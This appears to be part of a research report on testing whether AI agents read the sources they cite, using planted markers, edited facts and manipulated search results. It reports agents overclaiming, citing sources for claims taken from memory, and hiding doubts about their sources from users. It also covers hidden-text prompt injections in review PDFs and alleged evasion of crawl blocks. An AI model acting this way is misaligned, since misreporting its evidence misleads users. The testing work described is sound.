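In unsupported composition, the agent combines correct findings into a conclusion that no source tested. For instance, one report claimed that three techniques for making models more efficient would together keep them fast at any size. Each technique had improved efficiency in some settings, but none of the evidence covered all three at once. An agent could read every source in full and find no warning against this conclusion.

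In premature closure, an agent describes evidence that is only suggestive with words such as "definitively proves". A user's question can also encourage overclaiming. When users asked which of two approaches was more promising, the agents tended to choose one and leave out the qualifications that counted against it.

Summaries provide a more direct test, because the model has the text in front of it. Singha Roy and colleagues describe a test by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), who examined about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten language models. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the texts did, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralise as summaries by people. So a model can lose a qualification even when it works directly from the text.

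Conversely, an agent can improve a report without the full documents. In another experiment, Singha Roy and colleagues asked Luna and Sonnet to revise their reports using either the full documents or only the evidence that SmoothScore had extracted from them. Luna's extracts were about a tenth as long as the documents. Its score on an expert-written marking scheme rose by 4.4 points with the extracts and 4.1 with the full documents. Sonnet's score rose by 12.0 points with the extracts and 9.7 with the full documents. An agent that saw only well-chosen extracts may therefore produce a report with suitable qualifications.

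### What a missing qualification can show

Some qualifications are much better evidence than others of how an agent got its information, and averages over many claims hide this. An investigator learns little from whether the agent mentions a limitation that appears in the abstract, the search snippet and the conclusion. A limitation that appears only in the body of the document is more useful, especially if most readers would consider it too important to leave out.

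An investigator with access to the same agent could measure how informative a particular qualification is. Suppose a trial found that a drug worked, but only in patients under 50, and that the search snippet leaves out the age limit. The investigator runs the agent 20 times with the snippet and 20 times with the full paper, using the same question and instructions. If the agent mentions the limit in 4 of the runs with the snippet and 18 of the runs with the paper, the ratios are:

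omission: (16 / 20) ÷ (2 / 20) = 8 in favour of the snippet

mention: (18 / 20) ÷ (4 / 20) = 4.5 in favour of the full paper

With these invented numbers, the omission is much stronger evidence than a typical overclaim by Luna, which has a ratio of 1.3. If the agent mentioned the limit in only 6 of the 20 runs with the full paper, the ratio for an omission would fall to (16 / 20) ÷ (14 / 20), or about 1.1. The omission would then reflect how the agent writes more than what it saw.

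The ratio of 8 also applies only when comparing the snippet with the full paper. If the agent may instead have read a news story that left out the age limit, you can't tell from the agent's omission whether it read the story or the snippet.

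## Facts planted in a source

A missing qualification is hard to interpret because agents leave out much of what they read. A tester who controls a page can get clearer evidence by adding a marker, an arbitrary fact that appears nowhere else. If the marker is hard to guess and an agent's answer contains it, the answer must come from that page in some way.

Dictionary publishers used this idea long before AI agents existed. The first edition of the *New Oxford American Dictionary*, published in 2001, included an invented word, "esquivalience", defined as the wilful avoidance of one's official responsibilities. Landymore reports in *Perplexity Just Got Caught Breaking the Rules Red-Handed* that the word later appeared on Dictionary.com, credited to a different dictionary. Two dictionaries are very unlikely to invent the same word with the same meaning independently, so somebody had copied the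 entry. But Dictionary.com may have copied it from the other dictionary without ever looking at the *New Oxford*.

### Reddit's test post

Reddit, a discussion site, licenses its users' posts to some AI companies and tries to stop others from collecting them. In October 2025 it sued Perplexity, whose "answer engine" searches the web and writes answers with citations, and three companies that collect data from Google's search results. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) describes a "test post" that only Google's crawler, the software that gathers pages for its search engine, could reach. Within hours, Perplexity was answering queries with the post's contents.

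A few hours is too short for a company to train a model on new text and release it, so Perplexity's system must have retrieved the post's contents rather than learned them in training. If the post was as restricted as Reddit claims, the contents probably came through Google. Reddit concludes that Perplexity or another defendant had scraped Google's results pages.

Reddit's description of the test leaves out the wording of the post and the queries. If a query repeated words from the post, Perplexity could have taken them from the query. Asking the same questions before publishing the post would have ruled this out. Search Engine Journal's *Perplexity Responds To Reddit Lawsuit Over Data Access* reports that the complaint does not specify which company supplied which data.

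Even if Reddit's allegations are true, the test doesn't show that Perplexity opened the post. *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes the alleged conduct as taking snippets of Reddit content from Google's results. A short post might fit entirely in a snippet, so Perplexity could have repeated and cited the post without visiting it.

Perplexity replied publicly that it summarises Reddit discussions and cites them. Bloomberg's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025) reports that it called the lawsuit a "show of force" in Reddit's negotiations with Google and OpenAI. Perplexity also said that it had never trained AI models on content, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare documents stealth crawlers*. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain the test post, since a system can retrieve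 a post without training on it.

In January 2026 Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that Reddit couldn't hold it liable for merely buying scraped data, and that a "daisy chain" of steps separated it from the alleged wrongdoing (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims*, 2026). A marker can't settle that dispute, because it would look the same in the answer no matter how many companies passed it along.

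On 31 July 2026, the federal court in Manhattan dismissed three of Reddit's six claims and let the other three go ahead, including the claim that the defendants bypassed Google's protections against automated access. At this stage a court decides only whether the allegations are plausible, so it has not established that the test worked as Reddit describes. In August one of the data companies, SerpApi, filed antitrust counterclaims about Reddit's robots.txt, the file that specifies which pages crawlers may collect (Rijo 2026, *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*). SerpApi alleges that Reddit gives Google a permissive version and everyone else a version that forbids crawling.

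The case was still under way in early September 2026, when Rijo reported on it. Perplexity has dropped its attempt to have the law firm Proskauer Rose defend it, after Reddit raised concerns that the firm had previously represented Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

A page that robots.txt allows only Google to crawl makes a weaker test than a page that only Google can reach, because other crawlers can ignore robots.txt.

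### Cloudflare's new domains

Cloudflare, which manages and protects traffic for many websites, had tested Perplexity a few months earlier. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe the test in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. They bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, added robots.txt files disallowing all bots, and asked Perplexity about the domains. Perplexity gave detailed information about their content.

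These pages should not have been in a search index or a model's training data, so Perplexity's system apparently fetched them to answer the questions. Because the questions were about specific domains, the test shows what the system did when pointed to a page, but not whether it would have found the page by itself.

When Cloudflare blocked the crawler in the same test, Perplexity drew on other websites instead, and its answers became less specific and lacked details from the original pages. Comparing answers with and without access shows which details depended on the page. An agent may still answer a question about a page it can't reach, so an answer alone is poor evidence of access. Corral and colleagues do not report how many questions they asked or how they judged whether an answer was specific.

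Cloudflare responded by removing Perplexity from its list of verified bots and blocking the crawling it had detected. Perplexity disputed the findings and denied that the undeclared crawler was its own.

### An invented disease

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light. The team published two blog posts and two preprints about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it.

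Copilot could have produced its remark from the name alone, by treating a medical-sounding word in the question as a real disease. Gemini's answer is better evidence because it gives the cause that the team had invented, although a lucky guess is possible if the question mentioned screens or light.

The best evidence comes from conversations in which the user never mentioned the disease. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she had described pink eyelids and time spent in front of a screen to a chatbot. It first suggested more common explanations, such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and eventually bixonimania. The chatbot must have got the name from something the team had written, or from someone who had repeated it.

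It is less clear which text the chatbots used. One of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 6 May, so they couldn't have used it for the answers they gave in April. Those answers must have drawn on the blog posts or the other preprint.

Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment mainly as a demonstration of how text from the web gets into training data. But web search seems a likelier source for the earliest answers, at least for Copilot, which can search with Bing. Developers usually release models many months after collecting the training data. Without records of what the chatbots retrieved, nobody can tell whether their answers came from web search or training data.

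The preprints contained warnings that became more obvious further into the text. The title of the May preprint mentions an "r-BS design". Its abstract refers to skin types Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI. It also defines blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that is mostly green to red. Otherwise, the abstract reads like an ordinary study's. The methods section then describes the participants as "fifty made-up individuals", and the funding section thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". Smithsonian magazine reports that at least one preprint also contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up", although that sentence is not in the May preprint.

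Even so, a reference to the disease appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In November 2024, *Cureus* published Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. According to Osmanovic Thunström, a published paper cited her team's work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. *Cureus* retracted the study in March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), cites three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra disagreed with the decision.

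### What it means to miss a warning

Smithsonian magazine infers that the scientists who cited the preprints had not read them, which is a reasonable conclusion about people. Suppose 2 in 100 researchers who read a whole preprint would still cite it as real, compared with 40 in 100 of those who saw only the abstract or found the reference elsewhere. Someone who hadn't read the full text would then be 20 times as likely to cite it as real. But the citation wouldn't show whether that person had seen the abstract, copied the reference or received it from a chatbot.

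The same inference is much weaker for a language model, because a model can have the words "made-up individuals" in its context and still answer a question about the disease from the abstract. In a system with several models, one may read the warning and pass on an extract that leaves it out. If a model repeated the false claim in 30 of 100 runs with the full text and 40 of 100 with only the abstract, the likelihood ratio would be just 1.3.

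These numbers are invented, and the bixonimania experiment provides no real ones because it did not establish which text each chatbot had received. A tester could measure the real numbers by putting the whole preprint into a model's context and asking the same question many times. One answer would not be enough, since Futurism reports that ChatGPT gave inconsistent answers about the disease within days.

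A model's mention of the made-up participants is better evidence that it received the methods section, as long as it could not have learned about them elsewhere. It now can, because news stories have described the warnings at length. A model can therefore explain that bixonimania is fake without receiving any part of the preprints.

### Markers at different depths

A tester can place a different marker at each depth of a page. The design below uses a page about an invented community garden, with five numbers that nobody is likely to act on.

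| Position | Marker | Least access that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Garden plan 418 | The title in a list of search results |
| Snippet | 273 tulip bulbs | The extract in the search results |
| Opening paragraph | 906 paving stones | The start of the page |
| Table halfway down | 152 labels in the herb bed | The table, perhaps through a search within the page |
| Last footnote | 687 hooks in the shed | The footnote, perhaps through a search within the page |

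The test would work as follows:

1. The tester draws the numbers at random and puts each one in only one place on the page.
2. Once the agent's search tool can find the page, the tester records the title and snippet it returns. A website can suggest a description, but the search engine may choose a different extract.
3. The tester asks for a short report on the garden without mentioning any of the marked details, and repeats this in many new conversations.
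4. In other conversations, the tester asks directly about each detail, such as the number of hooks in the shed.
5. The tester repeats both kinds of question with the tools turned off, and again with the full page pasted into the context.

Asking an agent directly about the planted facts gives it a reason to open a page that it would otherwise have cited from the snippet. Direct questions therefore show what the agent can find when it needs to. A general request gives a better indication of how it normally treats a source.

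If only the title and snippet markers appear in the report, the agent may not have opened the page. If the number of labels appears, a model received text from the middle of the page. That model may not have received everything above that text, and a different model may have written the report.

When a sentence repeats a marker, its citation satisfies the causal condition in Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation, as long as the agent had no other source for the marker. If the page hadn't contained the number 152, the agent would almost certainly have written something else. But this applies only to that sentence, because the agent could have written the rest of the paragraph from memory and cited the same page.

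### The chance of guessing a marker

There are 900 three-digit numbers from 100 to 999. If the tester picks one at random, an agent that makes a single guess without access to it has a 1 in 900 chance of being right:

P(match) = sum over all numbers g of P(agent guesses g) × 1/900 = 1/900

This is true even if the agent strongly prefers some numbers. An agent that always guesses 250 will be right in one of every 900 tests on average. Simkin and Roychowdhury could not rely on this when they estimated the chance of repeating a misprint, because nobody had chosen the wrong page numbers at random. A tester who picks a memorable number such as 123 or 500 cannot rely on it either.

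With five markers and one guess for each, the chance of at least one match is 1 − (899/900)⁵, or about 1 in 180. The chance of matching two particular markers is 1 in 810,000.

The tester should count a number only if the agent attaches it to the right detail. If a report contains 40 different three-digit numbers unrelated to the garden, the chance that at least one of the five markers is among them by coincidence is 1 − (860/900)⁵, or about one in five.

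### Why silence is weak evidence

An agent may see a planted fact, such as the number of hooks in a shed, and have no reason to mention it. Leaving the fact out is stronger evidence that the agent didn't read the source if the agent usually mentions the fact when the text is in its context. Runs with the page pasted into the prompt measure how often it does.

The table below compares an agent that received the text with one that had to guess. The last column assumes that both cases were equally likely before the test.

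| Mentions the marker when it has the text | Ratio for a mention, in favour of access | Ratio for silence, in favour of no access | Probability of access after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 1.1 | 47% |
| 50% | 450 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 810 | 10 | 9% |

Suppose an agent with access to the source would mention a planted footnote only one time in ten. If the agent doesn't mention it, the probability of access falls only from 50% to 47%, whereas a mention would raise it to about 99%. Direct questions are useful because an agent that has the text should answer them correctly most of the time, so a wrong answer or an admission that it doesn't know is stronger evidence than not mentioning the footnote.

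Repeating the test also helps. If an agent always receives the footnote and mentions it 10% of the time, the chance that it never mentions it in 20 independent runs is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Silence in all 20 runs is therefore about 8 times as likely if the agent never receives the footnote. But the agent may open the page in one run and rely on the snippet in the next, so the result describes its usual behaviour and can't show whether it opened the page for a particular report.

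### Testing whether a database holds a document

Some systems search a private database instead of the open web, and outsiders may want to know whether the database includes a particular document. Security researchers use the term "membership inference" for trying to find this out. In a black-box test, the tester can only send questions and read the answers, without seeing the database or the passages the system retrieves.

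The simplest version of this test is to paste in a passage and ask the system whether its retrieved documents contain it. The passage helps the system find the document if it is there. But the model may answer yes merely because the passage is in the question, and the operator may have told it not to discuss its sources.

Questions about details that only the document contains avoid the first problem. If the tester asks 20 yes-or-no questions, and a system without the document would guess correctly half the time, that system has only a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. But if the document has been public for years, the model may know some of the answers from training. The tester should therefore ask the same model, or at least a similar one, the same questions without the database and compare the scores.

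A marker makes this comparison easier because a model without the document should do no better than chance. The document's owner can plant several markers before sharing it, and can give each recipient a copy with different numbers. If one of those numbers later appears in an answer, the owner can tell which copy it came from.

A positive result is still weak evidence that the system read the document before citing it in a particular report. These databases usually split documents into passages and retrieve a few for each question, so the test shows only that the system can find certain passages when someone asks about them. Those passages may not have been in the context when the system wrote an earlier report. A system whose database contains only a detailed summary of the document might also pass.

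### Hidden text in papers

Conference organisers can use hidden text to catch reviewers who break the rules by having a language model write their reviews. They add an instruction in white or very small letters to the PDF of a submitted paper, telling a model to include a certain phrase in its review. A person looking at the page will normally miss the instruction, but software that extracts the text will pass it to the model.

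If the planted phrase appears in the review, someone probably gave the PDF to a model. This is evidence about who wrote the review, but it doesn't show how much of the paper the reviewer or the model read. The reviewer may have read all of it, and the model may have received only the page with the instruction.

The organisers must choose the phrase carefully because they are testing many people. If a human reviewer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing it by coincidence, 20,000 human-written reviews would produce about two false accusations. Requiring two unrelated phrases, each with that probability, would reduce the expected number to 0.0002. Drawing the phrases at random for each paper also prevents a reviewer's favourite expressions from causing repeated false alarms.

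A review that lacks the planted phrase is also weak evidence that no model read the paper. The model may ignore the instruction or warn the reviewer about it, and the reviewer can delete the phrase. AI developers also train models to resist instructions in documents, because attackers use such instructions to take control of agents. Some authors have hidden requests for favourable reviews in their own papers.

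A planted fact is a better test than a hidden instruction of whether an agent used a source, because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying anything. An agent that reads a hidden instruction and sensibly ignores it looks the same as one that never received it.

### How a marker can mislead

Search engines often choose a snippet to match the query. If the agent searches for the number of labels in the herb bed, the search tool may return that row of the table, and the agent will see a marker from deep in the page without opening the page. The tester therefore has to check the snippets from every run, not just those from a trial search.

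A tester cannot read the text of Claude's search results because Anthropic encrypts it. The tester could instead turn off the tool that opens pages and leave search on. If Claude still reports the marker from the table, the marker must have come from the search results. Repeating this test with markers at many depths on many pages could give a rough estimate of how much text the encrypted results contain.

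Stored copies cause a different error. An agent may report a marker number after the tester has removed the page, because a search company kept a copy. The tester can detect this by changing the number every day and recording when each one was used. If an agent reports Monday's number on Friday, it used text from a copy made on Monday, though the tester still can't tell how much of that copy the agent saw.

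Markers also spread when other people repeat them. Once a peer-reviewed paper had mentioned bixonimania, a chatbot could learn about the disease from that paper without finding the preprints or the blog posts. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the paper made language models more likely to treat the disease as real. A tester can search for the marker before each run, but the search will miss copies in private databases and on unindexed pages.

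A marker may enter the training data of new models, which can then produce it without reading the source. Running the test with tools turned off can reveal this, but a model may produce the marker in one conversation and not in another. It is safer to use new numbers for each model and to publish them only after the tests are finished.

A false statement on the public web can also mislead people. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that her team had consulted physicians and patients to limit the harm. But the May preprint stayed online for almost two years, until the server replaced it with a notice headed *Withdrawn* in April 2026. During that time, a chatbot could have told someone with sore eyes that they had a condition that doesn't exist.

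Most tests don't need a planted medical claim, because a harmless detail, such as a number of tulip bulbs, can show just as well whether an agent opened the page. The tester can also label the page as a test, but an agent that reads the label may decide not to cite the page and so appear never to have opened it. Testers can avoid misleading the public by using a private collection of pages with its own search tool, though an agent may search and open pages differently there than on the web.

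## Changing a fact in the source and asking again

A planted fact can show that text from a page reached an agent, but only for facts the tester invented. Most statements in a report concern real facts, which the model may also have learned in training. Value substitution tests these by replacing a fact in the source with a false one, asking the same question again and checking which value the model reports.

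*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) used this method to estimate how often models cite a passage for something they took from memory.

### The procedure

1. The model answers a question from a set of retrieved passages and cites them.
2. Software looks for a value, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages. It skips any value that is also in the question, because the model could copy it from there.
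3. The software replaces that value with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers the same question from the edited passages.
5. The software searches the new answer for the two values and classifies it.

One of the questions was when Apple made the first iPhone. The phone came out in 2007, and the edited passages said 1967. The new answer could take any of these forms:

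| New answer | Classification |
|---|---|
| 1967 | Followed the context |
| 2007 | Followed memory |
| "In the 2000s" | Undetermined, because it gives neither value |
| "Either 1967 or 2007" | Undetermined, because it gives both |
| "1967, but the passages seem wrong, since it came out in 2007" | Followed the context, with an objection |

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered June 29, 1967 and cited two passages. The answer is absurd, but the citations are faithful because the date came from those passages. The other rows are invented.

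The classification applies only to the edited value. In another test, the model was asked who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The software changed the film's year from 1977 to 1952, and the model replied that Jerry Reed played the part in the 1977 film. The model seems to have taken the year from memory, but the test doesn't show where it got the actor's name, which was the answer to the question.

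### Origins in question answering

The method comes from research on conflicts between what a model has learned and what it reads. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced names, dates, numbers and places in passages that models had used to answer questions correctly. In one example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany".

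They summarised the results with a memorisation ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of answers that give the original value, and p_s is the share that give the substitute. The ratio excludes answers that give any other value. In tests of models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the ratio rose with model size.

The ratio also depends on training. Longpre and colleagues trained their models with one passage per question. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a model trained on several passages at a time, and the model's ratio was below 4% on one set of questions and below 9% on another.

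A low ratio can also mean that the model never learned the original answer. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio is uninformative in that case.

### How often models answered from memory

Abbas and colleagues applied the same ratio to answers with citations. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on 800 questions each, with five passages per question. For each model, between 542 and 613 answers contained a value the software could edit. The models always gave the same answer to the same prompt, so any change came from the edit.

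| Model | Followed memory | Rate | Cited, if from memory | Cited, if from context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with size, but most of the evidence for this comes from the smallest and largest models, and the confidence intervals for the three largest overlap. The family matters too, since Llama's rate is about twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

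Part of the rise probably reflects how much the models can answer from memory. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 of the claims but not for 205. When given the edited passages, it answered from memory on 13.2% of the first group and 2.9% of the second. It usually followed the edited passage even when it could produce the original value without one.

The last two columns show that a citation reveals little about where a claim came from. The four larger models cited passages for nearly all their claims, including those that came from memory. In the edited run, the passages cited for claims from memory gave a different value. In the original run, they gave the same value as the model, so a reader who checked the links would have found nothing wrong.

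The rates leave out the 19% to 24% of answers that the software could not classify. For Qwen2.5-14B, that is about 125 of 545 answers. The share of all answers that came from memory would be about 10% if none of these did, and 33% if all of them did. The true figure is probably far from either extreme, but the confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

### Dates left in the titles

An earlier version of the test gave much higher rates because the software had edited the text of each passage but not its title. For example, a passage about the 2016 Summer Olympics might have "2029" in its text but still have "2016" in its title. A model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title, but the software counted the answer as coming from memory.

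Abbas and colleagues discovered this when people checked 97 of the software's classifications. The checkers disagreed with 18 of them, and 15 of those disagreements had this cause. Depending on the model and the questions, the original value was still visible in a title or the question for 31% to 95% of the answers classified as coming from memory.

| Model and question set | Before correction | After correction |
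|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, short factual questions | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, short factual questions | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, short factual questions | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions needing explanations | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions needing lists | 16.2% | 2.4% |

The last two corrected rates rest on only four and three answers from memory.

Replacing every copy of a number removes only the direct statements of a fact, so even the corrected edit can leave clues. If a passage says that a film came out a year after another film from 1976, a model can work out 1977 even though that number appears nowhere in the text.

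### The size of the edit

The results also depend on how far the software moves a date. Abbas and colleagues tried three distances on two models:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

This pattern is hard to explain if following memory means ignoring the passages. A model that ignored them would keep its own date equally often at every distance, because the size of the change couldn't affect its answer. So Qwen2.5-7B can't have ignored the passages for much more than 4.6% of claims. By that reasoning, at least 11.7 of the 16.3 points in the last row, or about 72%, come from answers in which the false date itself made the model answer from memory.

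The same calculation for the default setting gives 3.6 of 8.2 points, or 44%. That estimate is less certain because the confidence intervals for the two smaller distances overlap.

The rate also rose when the prompt included example answers, from 5.4% with none to 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

### Reading a false fact and not believing it

A model that keeps its own value may therefore have read the edited one and rejected it. This is the most serious problem with using value substitution to test whether a model used a source, because rejecting a false fact is often good judgement. In another example, the software changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866, centuries after the empire fell. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037, which was reasonable.

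Such an answer doesn't even show that the model's original citation was unfaithful. Qwen may have taken 1037 from the passage in the first run and used its memory only after the edit made the passage absurd. Wallat and colleagues' definition allows for this, but the test would still classify the claim as coming from memory.

Some answers show directly that the model had detected the edit. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B gave a date in 2029, as the edited passages did, and cited two of them. It added that the dates seemed unusually high and could be an error.

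Abbas and colleagues found 140 answers from Qwen2.5-14B that contained both values and objected to the source, about a quarter of those tested. Llama produced five such answers, Qwen2.5-7B one and the smaller models none. The software originally discarded these answers as undetermined, but the researchers later counted them as following the context because they reported the passages' value. Excluding them would raise the rate for Qwen2.5-14B from 13.3% to 20.0%.

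The researchers identified objections with a list of phrases they wrote after reading this model's answers, so they may have missed objections that other models worded differently. Impossible future dates explain few of the 140 objections. Even when the software moved dates by only two to five years, Qwen2.5-14B objected in 43 answers.

In these 140 answers, the model read the false value in the passages, recalled a different one from memory, and still reported the false one. It could have made the same comparison and reported the remembered value without comment. The software would then have classified the answer as coming from memory, and nothing in the text would show that the model had considered the passage.

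A model's internal activity can also reflect that a statement is false when its answer doesn't mention this. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a method that translates activity in a model's middle layers into words. When they put a false fact in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the translations more often than when the prompt contained no fact. This could help distinguish text that a model processed as false from text that had no effect on it. However, the facts were in the developer's instructions, not in retrieved passages, and the method requires access to the model's internals.

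### What human checkers made of the answers

After correcting the titles, Abbas and colleagues asked three graduate students to classify 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B. The students saw the question, the edited passages and the answer, but not which value the software had changed or how it had classified the answer.

Each student agreed with the software on 77% to 82% of the answers, and the students' majority verdict agreed with it on 83% (kappa 0.66). Pairs of students agreed on 75% to 81%, so the software agreed with the students about as often as they agreed with one another.

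In 18 of the 20 cases where the majority of the students disagreed with the software, the software had classified the answer as following the context, while the students thought it came from memory. In 15 of these, the answer gave the passages' value along with an objection to it. Abbas and colleagues suggest that people treat an obviously false answer as the model's own mistake, even when it repeats the passage accurately.

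If the students were right, the true rate is higher than 13.3%. But they saw only the text, so they could tell no better than the software whether the model had disbelieved a passage or ignored it.

### Editing what an agent's search tool returns

In these experiments, the passages were always in the prompt, so the experiments tested only whether the model used them. A live agent chooses its own searches and may never encounter the edited text, so the tester has to control either the page or the tool that delivers it. Anthropic's built-in search rejects altered results, but a tester can connect the model to a different search tool and edit the results before they reach the model.

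Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, did this with a commercial search service. A second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rewrote the titles, extracts and addresses in the search results so that they supported a plausible wrong answer. In one example, the results named a former German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, as the current one. Most of the 14 agents in the main experiment were small or open models, but the researchers also tested four leading ones on 90 questions:

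| Model | Received the false value | Reported it, if received | Reported it, if also correct without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 52% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 59% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 49% | 35% |

The differences between models in the last two columns are well within the margin of error. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

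The first column matters because an agent can't report a false value it never received. Sonnet received the false value on 54 of the 90 questions and reported it on 32 of those, or 59%. A tester who didn't check the search records would divide 32 by 90 and get 36%.

As with a planted marker, reporting the false value is strong evidence that the agent accessed the edited source, but failing to report it is only weak evidence that the agent didn't. On questions that Opus can answer correctly without searching, it will almost never give the false value if it hasn't received the edit, but it still avoids the false value 60% of the time when it has. The likelihood ratio in favour of no access is therefore only about 1 / 0.6, or 1.7.

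The type of edit also affects the results for agents. On average, the 14 agents reported a plausible wrong answer in 68.0% of the runs in which they received it. The rate was 36.9% for an invented name or an extreme number, and 12.6% for an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. The tool delivered the text the same way each time. Someone who tested only with unrelated answers might think the agents rarely used their search results.

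Agents also leave most of their doubts out of their final answers. When Qwen3-235B-Think reported a plausible false value from search, its reasoning mentioned a problem with the results 59% of the time, but none of the 670 final answers warned the user. A test that counts only objections in the final answer may therefore miss most of the cases in which an agent noticed the edit.

The test also doesn't show whether an agent would have opened the page, because its tool returned only extracts. A tester who controlled both the search snippets and the fetched pages could put a different false value in each. Suppose the true year is 2007, the snippet says 2005 and the page says 2009. An answer of 2005 would suggest the agent used the snippet, and 2009 would suggest it used the page. An answer of 2007 wouldn't show whether it had read either one.

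### Other pages with the true value

On the open web, a tester can usually edit only one page, and other pages still give the true value. An agent that reports the true value may have read the edited page, compared it with the others and used their value instead. In that case the answer came from the pages it read, even though it looks like an answer from memory.

*DRNoise* (2026) measured how agents respond when sources conflict. It has 100 research tasks, each with two sets of records from which an agent can work out the answer. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking document that directly stated a wrong answer.

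GPT-5.4 solved 82% of the tasks without the false document and 16% with it. It gave the planted answer on 80% of the tasks it had solved before, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so on 73% of the tasks it had solved. So one edited page can have a large effect even when better evidence is available. But the true answer took several steps to work out, and agents would probably resist the false page more often if other pages stated the truth just as plainly.

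A simulated search tool can remove these other pages. In *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026), a model wrote a new document for every search, and in one condition all the documents were false. GPT-5-mini still answered 60% of HotpotQA's Wikipedia-based questions correctly. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions are much more obscure, the agents' scores fell almost to zero.

Rousseau and colleagues note that correct answers in this condition may mean that the model is robust to bad evidence or that the questions were in its training data. Using obscure facts reduces this ambiguity because the model has no memorized answer to give, but the results may not apply to the well-known facts that agents also cite.

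Removing a source instead of editing it gives the model no altered fact to disbelieve, but an answer that disappears along with its source may still have been in the model's memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed every document that supported the answer from a search tool's collection. MiniMax M2.5, an open model, had answered 44.5% of the questions with no tools, counting a question as answered if any of four attempts was correct. With the search tool available but the supporting documents gone, it answered only 8.0%. The fruitless searches apparently led it away from answers it could have given from memory.

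### Facts that change by themselves

Testers can avoid planting false information by asking about facts that changed after a model's training ended. The training data has the old value, and the web has the new one. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) used the deaths of public figures and the ends of their terms in office. The computer scientist Tony Hoare, for example, died in March 2026.

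Each event had a direct and an indirect question. For example, the direct question asked whether Hoare was alive, and the indirect one asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword for a new book. The test included an indirect question only if the agent recommended the person every time with search turned off. If the agent stopped recommending that person with search turned on, it had probably found the news.

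The agents could find the change but often didn't look for it. At high reasoning effort, nearly all of them answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. On the indirect questions, accuracy was typically 27.5 points lower when models used their own search tools.

Search records help show whether an agent disbelieved a false page or never saw it. In tests with a shared search tool, most of the failures on deaths came from agents that never searched to check whether the person was still alive. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 23% of these questions, even at high effort. In those cases it made its recommendations from memory and never saw a false page that it could have rejected.

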